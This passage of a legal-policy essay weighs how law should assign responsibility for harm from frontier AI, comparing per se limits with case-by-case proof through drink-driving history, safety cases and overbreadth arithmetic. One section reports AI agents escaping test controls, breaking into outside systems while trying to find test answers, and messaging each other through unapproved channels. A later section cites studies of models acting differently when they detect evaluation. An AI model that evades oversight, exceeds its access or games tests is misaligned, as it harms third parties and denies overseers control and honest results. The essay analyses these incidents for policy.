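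| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful break-ins | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | none |
| The new model helps the same people | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| The new model also attracts 500 beginners | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 25 |
| A rival's equally good model had already done all this | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 0 |

If the model helps only the same 1,000 people, investigators might find that the intruders used it in all 30 break-ins, although 20 would have happened without it. A headline about 30 AI-assisted attacks would overstate the model's effect threefold, since it added only 10. Looking only at success rates can understate the effect, because it misses beginners who would never have tried without the model.

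The figures also show why uplift is hard for courts to use. Van der Merwe and colleagues' example of misuse is a criminal who could not have made a computer worm without the model. Few real cases will be so clear. Suppose each of the 30 hospitals sues and has to show that, more likely than not, its own break-in would not have happened without the model. Without other evidence, the chance that this is true of any one hospital is one in three, so all 30 lose, even though the model added ten break-ins. If the beginners also attack, the chance rises to 25 in 45, or about 56 per cent, and all 45 hospitals could win, including 20 that intruders would have hit anyway. A legislature can avoid this difficulty because it needs only the totals.

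A developer whose model gave no uplift, as in the last row, may still have done something wrong. A shopkeeper who hands a burglar a crowbar, knowing what it is for, helps with the burglary even if the shop next door sells crowbars too. Criminal law doesn't generally require a contribution to have been necessary. In Simester's example, two attackers each stab the same victim, who dies from the combined loss of blood. Both have caused his death, even if one wound was much worse.

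Low uplift therefore weakens the case for restricting the model more than it clears the developer. A law that removes the model achieves little if removal would prevent hardly any break-ins. Low uplift also helps the developer under Ferzan's approach, because someone who adds very little risk needs only a modest justification for doing so.

### Stolen and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help. If a thief copies them, the developer is in much the same position as the woman who left her gun in the car. The developer did not encourage the thief or knowingly help him, so neither Baker nor Simester and von Hirsch would charge the developer with his later crimes. Duff and Marshall's civic duty might apply if the developer's security was poor.

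English civil law can make someone pay for a theft they carelessly allowed without treating them as a thief. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a case that Simester cites, a decorator went out for two hours and left a customer's front door unlocked. A thief walked in, and the decorator had to pay for what the thief took. A similar duty for AI developers to guard their models' weights, with penalties for leaving them exposed, seems easy to justify. It would not make the developer a party to whatever a thief did with the weights.

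A developer who publishes a model's weights supplies them deliberately, so she cannot claim to be a victim. But she may know only that a few of a million strangers will misuse the model, not who they are or what they will do. A brewer knows with near certainty that some of his customers will drive home drunk, and nobody considers him their accomplice. So Baker's test would probably not cover most developers who publish weights.

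Ferzan's approach fits publication better because it considers the control a developer gives up. A developer who rents out access to a model can close a user's account, but she cannot recall published weights that people have already downloaded, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Her last chance to take precautions is before publication, so it is reasonable to demand a careful assessment of uplift then, even if it would be unfair to hold her responsible for each later crime.

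### Damage that no person chose

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did damage that nobody had asked for. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI was measuring their capabilities. OpenAI concluded that a main cause was the agents' attempt to cheat by finding the test answers.

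Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were involved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that two independent research firms had also published reports on the incident. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm briefing by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

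If an AI agent counted as a responsible adult, its choice would break the chain of responsibility, as the heroin user's did. Some of what the agents did looks deliberate and informed. They divided up the work, and one wrote in its reasoning that the access was arguably unauthorised.

But the reason for the rule does not apply to them. Simester illustrates that reason with an estate agent who lawfully put up a For Sale board outside a house. A competitor added a second board, and displaying two was an offence. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction because he had no control over the competitor. OpenAI, by contrast, built the AI agents, chose the test, reduced the safeguards and could have stopped the run. There is also no other person to hold responsible, because the law treats an AI system as property or software, which a court cannot convict.

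It makes more sense to treat the agent like a child, an animal or a natural force. Simester explains that the intervention of any of these frees the first person from responsibility only if it is extraordinary. In a New Zealand case, a man knocked a woman unconscious and left her on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. It would probably have decided otherwise if he had left her above the mark and a freak wave had reached her. In an English case from 1827, a man was held not to have caused his child's death when he offered the child a sip of alcohol and the child unexpectedly seized the glass and drank it all.

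OpenAI could argue that the break-in was extraordinary, because the agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. But a person can foresee the kind of thing that will happen without foreseeing how. Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar accident two years earlier. In their example, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and spreads around the world. (The July case was worse in one respect, because nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company.)

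Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when they should not have. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this, and testing resumed. Because agents had already behaved this way, the break-in was foreseeable. Whether a company knows what one of its teams knows bears on its fault, which is a separate matter.

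Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what a machine does because its maker could not predict it. Krook traces the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. If unpredictability excused developers, those with the least predictable systems would bear the least responsibility, which seems backwards. American civil law, by contrast, makes keepers of wild animals pay for the damage the animals do, even if the keepers took every care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably come under the same doctrine, although courts are reluctant to extend it.

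California has adopted something close to the rule for children and animals. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The section covers only civil claims and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, has applied since 1 January 2026.

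Criminal law has no such rule for hacking. The main American hacking statute requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm online should be an offence. That offence might not cover the July incident, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. An offence meant to cover such cases would have to apply to testing or training.

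The July incident also weakens an objection to limits on training, because it shows that a model can do damage before its developer decides to release it. Simester and von Hirsch, according to Ferzan, argue that a state treats a person like a child if it forbids her something harmless merely because she may later be tempted to do harm. A laboratory could say the same of a training limit, since it might never release the model or might release it only once it was safe. The objection still has some force for a laboratory that would keep its model fully isolated, if it can show that its isolation works.

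An AI agent may also cause harm through people it hires. Krook describes a website where agents pay humans to run errands. One listing was for bringing a cold Pepsi to the agent's user at the door of a club in Barcelona. If the package instead held something harmful and the courier did not know, he would not have made an informed choice. Like the agent, he would then not break the chain of causation, and the inquiry would go back to the user and the developer.

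### Many developers who each add a little

When ten developers release similar models, each can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing to the harm. In the last row of the table, a new model causes no extra break-ins because a rival's equally good model is already available. There would still be 45 break-ins if either model were removed, but only 20 if both were. OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities, but a developer could use the same fact as a defence.

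Criminal law usually ignores trivial contributions to a harm. Simester gives the example of a doctor who takes a blood sample from a patient dying of stab wounds and so shortens his life by perhaps a minute. The law would not count the doctor as a cause of death. But if she took the blood to make sure the patient died before midnight, because she would then inherit a fortune, Simester doubts that we would still dismiss her contribution as too small to matter. Her contribution is real in both cases, and the law ignores it in the first only because it is seldom worth pursuing. A developer who contributes only slightly to a danger is therefore not necessarily innocent, though it would usually be absurd to prosecute her for all the resulting harm.

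In the river case, Duff and Marshall suggest a duty not to contribute even slightly to a serious accumulative harm, based partly on fairness to everyone else who refrains. People will disagree about what that duty requires, so a government has reason to specify what each person may do. A common limit on AI would similarly spare courts from working out each developer's share of the harm.

If one company's release prompts three rivals to rush out their own, some of the added danger comes from the rivals' choices. Simester and von Hirsch would not hold the first company responsible for its rivals' conduct. It is responsible for its own contribution, and a rule that applies to all four companies addresses the remaining danger.

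Such a rule is fair only if it covers enough contributors to make a difference. If a town forbids one family to dump rubbish in the river while everyone else carries on, the water stays dirty and the family has bought a bin for nothing. A country that limits its own developers while equally capable models remain available from abroad would have to show that its limit still reduces the danger, or that other countries are likely to follow.

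## Deciding whether case-by-case proof would work

A law against dangerous driving leaves a court to decide, after hearing the evidence, whether a particular driver was dangerous. A speed limit specifies in advance what is illegal. Lawyers call the first kind of law a standard and the second a rule. A legislature worried about frontier AI could write a standard, such as "do not release an unreasonably dangerous model", and have a court or regulator apply it case by case. If that worked, the law would restrict all the dangerous models and no harmless ones, so a per se limit would be unnecessary.

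The usual reasons for preferring a rule to case-by-case proof are practical. It is easier to prove that someone exceeded a numerical limit than that their conduct was dangerous. People who want to comply with a rule know what to do. Violators have less chance of arguing their way out of a conviction, which should make the rule a better deterrent. A rule also doesn't depend on how safe people think they are.

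The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to decide in advance where the line should go, while a standard takes more work each time it is applied. Rules are therefore most worthwhile for things people do often. British drivers make millions of trips every day, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could probably examine each model individually. The case for a fixed line on AI must therefore depend mainly on whether those examinations would give the right answer.

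### From unfitness to 80 milligrams

Until 1967, English prosecutors had to prove in each drunken-driving case that drink had made the driver unfit. Doctors often disagreed about that, as the trade magazine Commercial Motor recalled. In February 1966, Barbara Castle, the Minister of Transport, told the House of Commons that prosecutors rarely brought a case against anyone with less than 150 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood unless there had been an accident (Hansard, 1966). In the last quarter of 1964, London courts acquitted a third of the drivers who stood trial with more than 200 milligrams, and nearly half of those with between 150 and 200.

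It is hard to believe that so many of them were fit to drive. Castle cited research from several countries, mainly a study by Indiana University, which found that the average risk of an accident began to rise at about 40 milligrams. The risk was about twice as great at 80 or more, and twenty times as great at 160 or more. The courts had to take the drivers' alcohol readings into account, but the law gave no guidance on how much impairment to expect at each level.

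Castle's bill made the reading itself the offence. An election interrupted the bill's progress, but the Commons approved substantially the same measure that November, as Commercial Motor's *Annual Testing by 1970* (1966) reported. It became the Road Safety Act 1967.

She told the Commons that she had chosen a limit of 80 milligrams because it was better to start with "a level which rules out any possible injustice". Above that level, she said, all drivers were an unacceptable risk. But she also said her medical advisers thought the great majority of drivers would be impaired at 80, which implies that a minority would not be.

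Drivers also found it harder than the laboratory did to tell whether they were over the limit. Castle said that a practised drinker who had eaten well might need six pints of beer to reach it. Another MP asked her to agree that a woman weighing seven stone could reach it with one whisky. Duff and Marshall note that a legislature must either give drivers a way to find out their level or say that the law really means "don't drink and drive", so that anyone who drinks first knows she risks breaking it. A compute trigger is easier to predict, because an AI laboratory plans its training run and can count the operations beforehand. A capability threshold is more like the alcohol limit, since the AI laboratory learns only after training whether the model has reached it.

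A fixed limit also needs its own enforcement methods. Police who waited for visible signs of drink would miss many offenders. Castle proposed random roadside breath tests, which she expected to be the most controversial part of the bill. She also proposed that refusing to give a blood or urine specimen should carry the same penalty as being over the limit, so that guilty drivers could not escape punishment by refusing. An AI law would need a similar penalty for companies that refuse to let inspectors see their records or test their models.

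The old approach still had supporters after the Act came into force. Hansard (1968) records a backbench MP's bill that would have let magistrates spare a driver who was over the limit from disqualification if he proved he had been fit to drive. Courts would again have had to hear doctors disagree about whether a driver was fit.

### What the limits achieved

Deaths and serious injuries involving drivers who had been drinking fell by nearly a quarter, from about 13,000 a year before the 1967 Act to about 10,000 a year a decade later, according to a safety charity's figures in the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Forty years of the breathalyser* (2007).

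*Forecasting Highway Casualties*, a statistical study, modelled monthly casualties using traffic, rainfall and alcohol consumption, and confirmed an earlier researcher's finding that the Act had significantly reduced them. It also found that the Act accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance in casualties. That figure measures how much of the variation the Act explained, not how far it cut casualties. Casualties vary widely from month to month with traffic and weather, so even a useful law may explain little of the variation.

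The effect weakened over time, and by 1974 a working party was reviewing the law. A report by the research organisation TRL found that casualties in drink-drive accidents fell by about half between 1979 and 1988, with a sharp drop in 1983, when courts began to accept breath tests as evidence. The same legislation made seat belts compulsory, which complicates the comparison. Annual drink-drive deaths fell from 1,640 in 1979 to about 200 by 2017, when the Department for Transport's *Life-saving drink drive law turns 50* credited the limit with saving thousands of lives. But the limit stayed at 80 milligrams throughout those years, so a change in the limit cannot explain the decline. Better testing, seat belts, safer cars and changing attitudes presumably explain much of it, although the police could hardly have used breath tests as they did without a set limit.

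Scotland provides a cleaner experiment, because in December 2014 it lowered its limit from 80 to 50 while the rest of Great Britain stayed at 80. In *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, James and Francesconi studied more than 1.2 million accidents between 2009 and 2016. They compared Scottish local authorities with those in England and Wales, then with those near the border only, and then with authorities whose accident rates had been following the Scottish trend. None of the comparisons showed a reduction in fatal, serious, slight or drink-related crashes.

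They suggest three explanations. Taxis and buses were no cheaper or easier to find than before. The police did not test or arrest more people. And many drink-drive crashes involve drivers far above even the old limit.

So England's experience in 1967 supports replacing a vague standard with a numerical limit, at least when new tests and plenty of publicity come with it. Scotland's experience suggests that lowering an existing limit achieves little without more enforcement. Governments still propose lower limits. In July 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry proposed cutting its limit from 80 milligrams to 30 (Sun, 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*). That October, with a cut still under discussion in England, Irving argued in a pub trade magazine that tougher enforcement would do more good and that a lower limit would hurt rural pubs (Irving,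 2026, *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*). The Scottish evidence supports her on enforcement but not on pubs, since James and Francesconi found no sign that pub employment had suffered.

### What "likely" would mean for a new model

A law that required proof of likely harm would have to say how likely. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a Pennsylvania case, a man put one bullet into a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the friend. The court upheld a murder conviction and put the probability of that outcome at 60 per cent or more. But as Johnson explains in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011), each pull was a separate act, and the chances were 20, 25 and about 33 per cent. No pull was more likely than not to kill, so a law that punished only conduct that would probably hurt someone would permit a single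 round of Russian roulette. For a catastrophe, the tolerable chance would have to be far smaller.

Choosing a percentage still leaves the problem that the probability of harm depends on what someone knows. The bullet was in the third chamber all along, so to someone who knew every fact the chances were zero, zero and one. Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, argues that most endangerment offences do not fit the usual idea of risk as a probability, because they punish people for creating risks that are supposed to exist whatever anyone believed at the time. Yet if a case comes to trial after the danger has passed and nobody was hurt, the probability of harm given all the facts is zero.

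Westen's solution is to treat risk as a counterfactual, like the judgments courts make about impossible attempts. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket could not have stolen anything, but he would have if the pocket had held a wallet. A court could similarly ask whether people would have died if a competent terrorist had subscribed to a model that a company released last year without incident.

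That seems a better question than asking for a percentage, but the answer depends on how far the court's hypothetical may depart from the facts. Many models will look dangerous if the court imagines a terrorist with a well-equipped laboratory and several trained colleagues, but none will if it imagines only the customers the company actually had. The legislature would have to specify which terrorist to imagine, which would bring it close to writing a fixed test.

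Johnson thinks probability can still be used to judge risk. Under the Model Penal Code, juries judge a risk from the circumstances "known to" the accused, which excludes both her mistaken beliefs and facts she didn't know. Malone knew there was one bullet and five chambers, so he took a real risk even though the outcome was already fixed.

Applied to AI, this approach would give a prosecutor less to work with if a laboratory never tested its model for dangerous abilities, because the laboratory would know fewer alarming facts about it. The law would therefore need a separate duty to test. A jury would also have trouble getting from the known facts to a probability. Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief reporter, had described the method in an earlier article as an estimate from common experience. People have plenty of experience with revolvers and a fair amount with large dogs (another of Johnson's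 cases concerns two that killed a neighbour), but none with a model that can do things no earlier model could do.

In other industries, engineers can often work from records of past failures. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that the proposed laws are meant to prevent, so statisticians have no past cases from which to estimate how often one would happen.

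A clean record must also be very long to show that a risk is very small. If something has gone right *n* times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 models without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 1 per cent per model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a possible safety target in which the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Demonstrating this from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Even then, the evidence would come from past models and might not apply to the new model being judged.

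Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to settle decisions on their own. They recommended using them to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the thresholds. They also noticed that companies setting thresholds tended to ask whether an ability could cause great harm and neglect how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

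### What a test can prove

Testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating the harm it will do, but tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model writes a working attack on a computer system, the tester knows it can, but if it fails, a better prompt, additional tools or further training might still bring the ability out.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, described several companies adding safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. When the evidence is this incomplete, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, because a criminal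 court that required proof of danger would have to acquit such a company, while a regulator that required proof of safety would have to refuse it permission.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows only that models can often tell the difference. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that awareness of being in a test also affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when they were aware than when they were not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that dangerous abilities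 could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to a test. An inspector who saw only a high score might have concluded that the agents were good at the task.

These weaknesses also affect capability thresholds, which rely on the same tests. They are less damaging if the legislature decides in advance what counts as passing and what happens when a result is unclear. In a trial about whether one model was dangerous, each side could hire experts to argue about these questions afresh, much as the doctors did before 1967.

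A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe the "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The developer of a weak model might argue that it could not cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer would have to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm.

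The history of safety cases is the best evidence against relying too heavily on the comparison with drink-driving. Industries such as energy and petrochemicals used to rely on fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said the rules did not encourage companies to think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative. So some dangerous industries moved from rules to case-by-case judgment while motoring law moved the other way. Frontier laboratories are more like chemical plants than motorists, because both are few in number, differ from one another, and employ people who can write a long technical argument.

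Critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable AI systems. If that is still true, a regulator who applied the presumption strictly would have to refuse every such system, which would differ little from a ban.

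The developer writes the safety case and also wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that once companies know how large a risk is, they have strong incentives to decide that it is acceptable. Committing to a maximum risk beforehand helps, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, warns that defenders of fixed limits tend to dwell on how badly individuals judge their own cases, and should not simply assume that a legislature judges better. This objection is stronger for AI than for driving, because AI companies know much more about their models than legislators do. But the companies are also less impartial, so an independent examiner with full access to the model would be preferable to either the company or the legislature.

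### Waiting until someone is hurt

The law could avoid predicting harm by waiting for it to happen and making the developer pay. The economist Steven Shavell explained when this works in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability uses what companies know about their own activities, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing them. It also saves the cost of supervising those who never cause harm. But it gives companies too little reason to take care if they couldn't pay for all the damage or would probably escape being sued.

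Suppose a company could pay at most $20 billion, and releasing its model carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. Another round of testing would cost $100 million and halve that chance.

| | Expected cost to the public | Expected bill for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Test first | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Saved by testing | $1 billion | $10 million |

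The testing is worth ten times what it costs, but a company that considered only its own costs would skip it. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. It would not help with losses that money cannot repair, such as deaths in a pandemic, and after a bad enough disaster there might be nobody left to sue or no court to hear the claim.

Shavell's argument is a good reason to act before harm occurs, but it does not show that the law should set a per se limit, because a regulator who examines each model before release also acts in time. To justify a per se limit, a legislature also needs to argue that individual examinations would be too unreliable or too slow.

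### The prosecutor's convenience

One may object that the state should not punish harmless people just to make prosecutors' work easier. If danger is hard to prove, the state can hire better experts. If it still cannot prove its case, the accused should go free, as in any other trial.

Duff and Marshall accept much of this. They say that saving a prosecutor trouble or money is not a good enough reason to weaken the conditions of criminal guilt. But they think administrative convenience can properly shape regulations. The state may require drivers to carry proof that their cars have passed a safety check because this makes the system easier to run, even though a missing document endangers nobody. Officials still have to weigh the burden on citizens and should not readily put their own convenience first. An AI regulator could similarly require laboratories to record how much computation they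 use, but it could not reasonably ask a court to convict a laboratory of endangering the public on the ground that endangerment is hard to prove.

If the legislature then makes it a crime to break the regulation, the prosecutor still has to prove every element of that offence. Her case will be easy, which can make the regulation look like a trick, but the laboratory, like the safe driver over the limit, is convicted only of breaking the regulation.

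The objection is strongest where individual proof would be accurate but expensive. A rich country can afford a few dozen careful investigations, and a company facing a ban has a good claim to one. The London trials of 1964, by contrast, were expensive and regularly ended in acquittals that were hard to believe. If AI tests cannot distinguish a safe model from one that is hiding a dangerous ability, spending more on lawyers won't make case-by-case proof reliable.

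### When to judge each system on its own facts

Case-by-case proof is the better choice when an examiner can tell dangerous systems from harmless ones with acceptable accuracy, either before they do damage or while the damage is still small enough for the developer to pay for. For example, an examiner can test a hospital's model for reading chest X-rays on thousands of old scans whose correct diagnoses doctors already know, and the hospital can insure against the model's mistakes. The examiner would learn almost nothing by comparison from the amount of computation used to train the model.

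The choice also depends on the number of applications and the size of the regulator's staff. Individual judgment suits a regulator with a dozen applications a year and enough engineers to read them much better than one with 10,000 applications and three engineers. Companies would soon learn that the second regulator reads only the summaries.

A general-purpose model well beyond its predecessors fails the first condition at present, because a reassuring test result means so little. It may also fail the second, if the harm would be too great to repair. The large weather model of the earlier example is easier. An inspector can check what its makers trained it on, so an individual exemption would be reasonable even under a law that otherwise used a fixed line. (How many such cases a line catches, and what that costs, needs separate treatment.)

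A legislature can also use both methods, as England does. The 1966 bill kept the old offence of impaired driving in force below the new limit, so a driver with 60 milligrams who was plainly unfit could still be guilty. Cahill warns in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* that legislatures often mix broad standards and narrow offences carelessly, which produces a bad criminal code. The English combination avoids this because the limit covers drivers whose readings alone are enough to convict them, and the impairment standard covers the rest. An AI law could do the same by setting a line above which no company may argue that its model is safe, while letting courts find that a model below the line was unreasonably dangerous.

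Castle's bill also let the minister change the limit by order, with Parliament's approval, as experience accumulated. An AI law needs such a power more, because tests may improve. If examiners learn to show reliably that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the best reason for refusing to hear the developer's argument will no longer apply.

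## Measuring and reducing the harmless cases a limit catches

A drink-driving limit of 80 milligrams catches a few drivers who are fit to drive and misses a few who become unfit after a single glass of wine. Overbreadth is the extent to which a rule catches cases that pose no unreasonable risk, such as the fit drivers here. The limit is also under-inclusive because it misses some unfit drivers. Moving it usually reduces one problem and makes the other worse.

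Laws against possessing burglars' tools have the same difficulty. Bystranowski and Mungan (2022), in *Proxy Crimes*, study offences that forbid one kind of conduct to prevent or punish another. A law against carrying any tool useful to burglars would let the police stop many burglars, but it would also catch many carpenters. Limiting it to tools with almost no honest use would spare most innocent people, but burglars could switch to crowbars. In a 1956 American case, a man was convicted after police found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw and a knotted rope in the boot of his car. The statute covered any tool that might reasonably be used in a crime, unless the owner could account for it. An appeals court reversed the conviction because such tools have so many lawful uses.

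A compute trigger involves the same choice. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and eight of them are dangerous. The invented figures below compare two possible limits.

| Limit | Models caught | Dangerous ones caught | Harmless ones caught | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Low | 60 | 7 | 53 | 1 |

Lowering the limit catches two more dangerous models and 38 more harmless ones. The dangerous model that both limits miss might be a small one trained on data about pathogens. A compute limit low enough to catch it would also catch nearly every other model, so the legislature would need a limit based on something other than compute.

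Developers can also respond to a published limit by staying just below it. Bystranowski and Mungan mention this kind of avoidance as one reason legislatures write broad offences, which can reach people who adjust their conduct to avoid a narrow one. Some overbreadth may therefore be deliberate.

Overbreadth is also easy to underestimate, because most of the harmless models a ban covers will never be built. A regulator who counted only the harmless developers she had prosecuted would miss those who obeyed the law and gave up their projects.

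### More than half

Philosophers have paid less attention to offences like drink-driving than to murder or theft. In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), Husak complained that theorists had made little progress on crimes that do not always cause harm. In a later book, he discussed what he called the majoritarian condition, which, as Duff and Marshall report it, requires that more than half of the people who commit such an offence cause harm or create an unjustified risk.

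The British alcohol limit probably meets this condition, since Barbara Castle's medical advisers thought the great majority of drivers would be impaired at 80 milligrams. A much lower limit might not, if most drivers who broke it were only slightly over it.

Duff and Marshall think the share of caught cases that must be dangerous depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the limit restricts people's freedom, so they would not always require a majority. That seems right, because it would be odd to require the same share for a rule that prevents minor car damage as for one that prevents epidemics.

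The condition also doesn't specify whom to count. Suppose 100 laboratories each want to train a model above a new limit, and ten of the models would be dangerous. When the legislature makes crossing the limit a crime, 88 of the 90 harmless projects stop, but only five of the ten dangerous ones do. Five of the seven laboratories that break the law have dangerous projects, so the law easily meets the condition, yet 90 of the 100 projects it forbids are harmless. If we count only lawbreakers, the condition can help show whether the convictions are fair, but it leaves out the burden on everyone who obeys.

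### People who know that they are safe

Husak calls someone "epistemically privileged" if, like a driver who has tested herself, she knows that she is fit to drive. Bystranowski and Mungan apply the term to anyone who justifiably and correctly believes that her conduct is not unreasonably risky. Punishing such a person is harder to justify than punishing someone who was merely lucky, because she did not gamble with anyone's safety.

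One defence of convicting a driver who broke the limit safely is that courts would struggle to distinguish her from drivers who were merely lucky. Any driver who got home without an accident can claim she knew she would. Husak still regards the safe driver's conviction as an unfortunate result that the law should tolerate "reluctantly". Duff and Marshall find it less troubling because they think she has a civic duty to obey a reasonable regulation.

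Another defence of fixed limits is that they help people whose judgment is impaired, such as a driver deciding after his third drink whether he is fit to drive. Husak objects that many of the offences these limits create have nothing to do with temptation. Bystranowski and Mungan reply that even sober people tend to interpret vague legal standards in their own favour. If so, a standard such as "do not release an unreasonably dangerous model" would be a poor guide for a company that had already announced a release date.

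Whether AI developers can know that their own model is safe depends on what they are building. The maker of a weather model can know this, but the maker of a new general-purpose model usually cannot. The developers with the best claim to know can often prove it by showing an inspector their training data. By contrast, a police officer at the roadside cannot quickly confirm that a driver holds her drink unusually well.

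### A break-even share

A simplified calculation can illustrate how the acceptable number of harmless cases depends on the stakes. It is not an established legal test.

Suppose that a share *q* of the systems a line catches is dangerous. Each dangerous system would cost society *L* if the law allowed it, after subtracting any good it would do. Forbidding a harmless system loses its benefit, *B*. For each system caught, a prohibition therefore saves *qL* on average and loses (1 − *q*)*B*. It pays when

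*qL* > (1 − *q*)*B*

Adding *qB* to both sides gives *q*(*L* + *B*) > *B*, so a prohibition pays when

*q* > *B* / (*L* + *B*)

| Cost of a dangerous system compared with the benefit of a harmless one | Share that must be dangerous | Harmless systems forbidden per dangerous one at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | about 9% | 10 |
| 100 times | about 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 times | about 0.01% | 10,000 |

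Suppose that a limit catches 50 models, of which one is dangerous. Each harmless model is worth $1 billion to society, and the dangerous one would do $100 billion of damage. Banning all 50 prevents $100 billion of damage and gives up $49 billion of benefits, so the ban is worthwhile even though 98 per cent of the models are harmless. If the dangerous model would do only $40 billion of damage, the ban would cost more than it saved.

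When *L* equals *B*, the break-even share is one half, the same as in the majoritarian condition. But Husak wants the limits of criminal law to rest on principles that protect people's rights, not on costs and benefits alone. He points out that criminal trials already reflect a preference for acquitting several guilty people over punishing one innocent person. If punishing an innocent person is five times as bad as letting a guilty one go, *B* is five times *L*, and the break-even share is five in six, or about 83 per cent. One half may therefore be too low a share for deciding whom to punish, and too high for deciding whether to stop projects that could kill thousands of people.

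The calculation also assumes that a ban stops every dangerous system and costs nothing to enforce. Bystranowski and Mungan's fuller economic model divides the population into potential offenders and law-abiding people. The gains from creating an offence are the harms that it deters and the harms that the police prevent by stepping in early. The losses are the innocent activities that people give up and the cost of investigating and punishing both the innocent and the guilty. A harsher penalty may deter more dangerous conduct, but it may also frighten more law-abiding people away from innocent activities.

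If responsible laboratories obey a ban and reckless ones ignore it, a much larger share of cases must be dangerous to justify the ban. Suppose that *L* is 10,000 times *B*, but most dangerous developers evade the ban or move abroad, so it prevents only 1 per cent of the harm. The harm prevented per dangerous system is then 100 times *B*, and the break-even share rises from about 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.

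### When a large enough loss justifies anything

Under the break-even rule, a rare catastrophe might justify a broad prohibition, but the rule would also justify almost any prohibition whose supporters set *L* high enough.

Suppose a campaigner claims that one in ten million readers of a chemistry textbook will use it to kill 10,000 people. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million, *L* is $100 billion. Suppose also that each harmless reader gets $1,000 of benefit. The break-even share is then about one in 100 million. The campaigner's claimed share is ten times as large, so following the rule would mean banning the book.

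The arithmetic is correct, but the campaigner invented the numbers. The calculation also assumes that a murderous reader could not find the same chemistry elsewhere.

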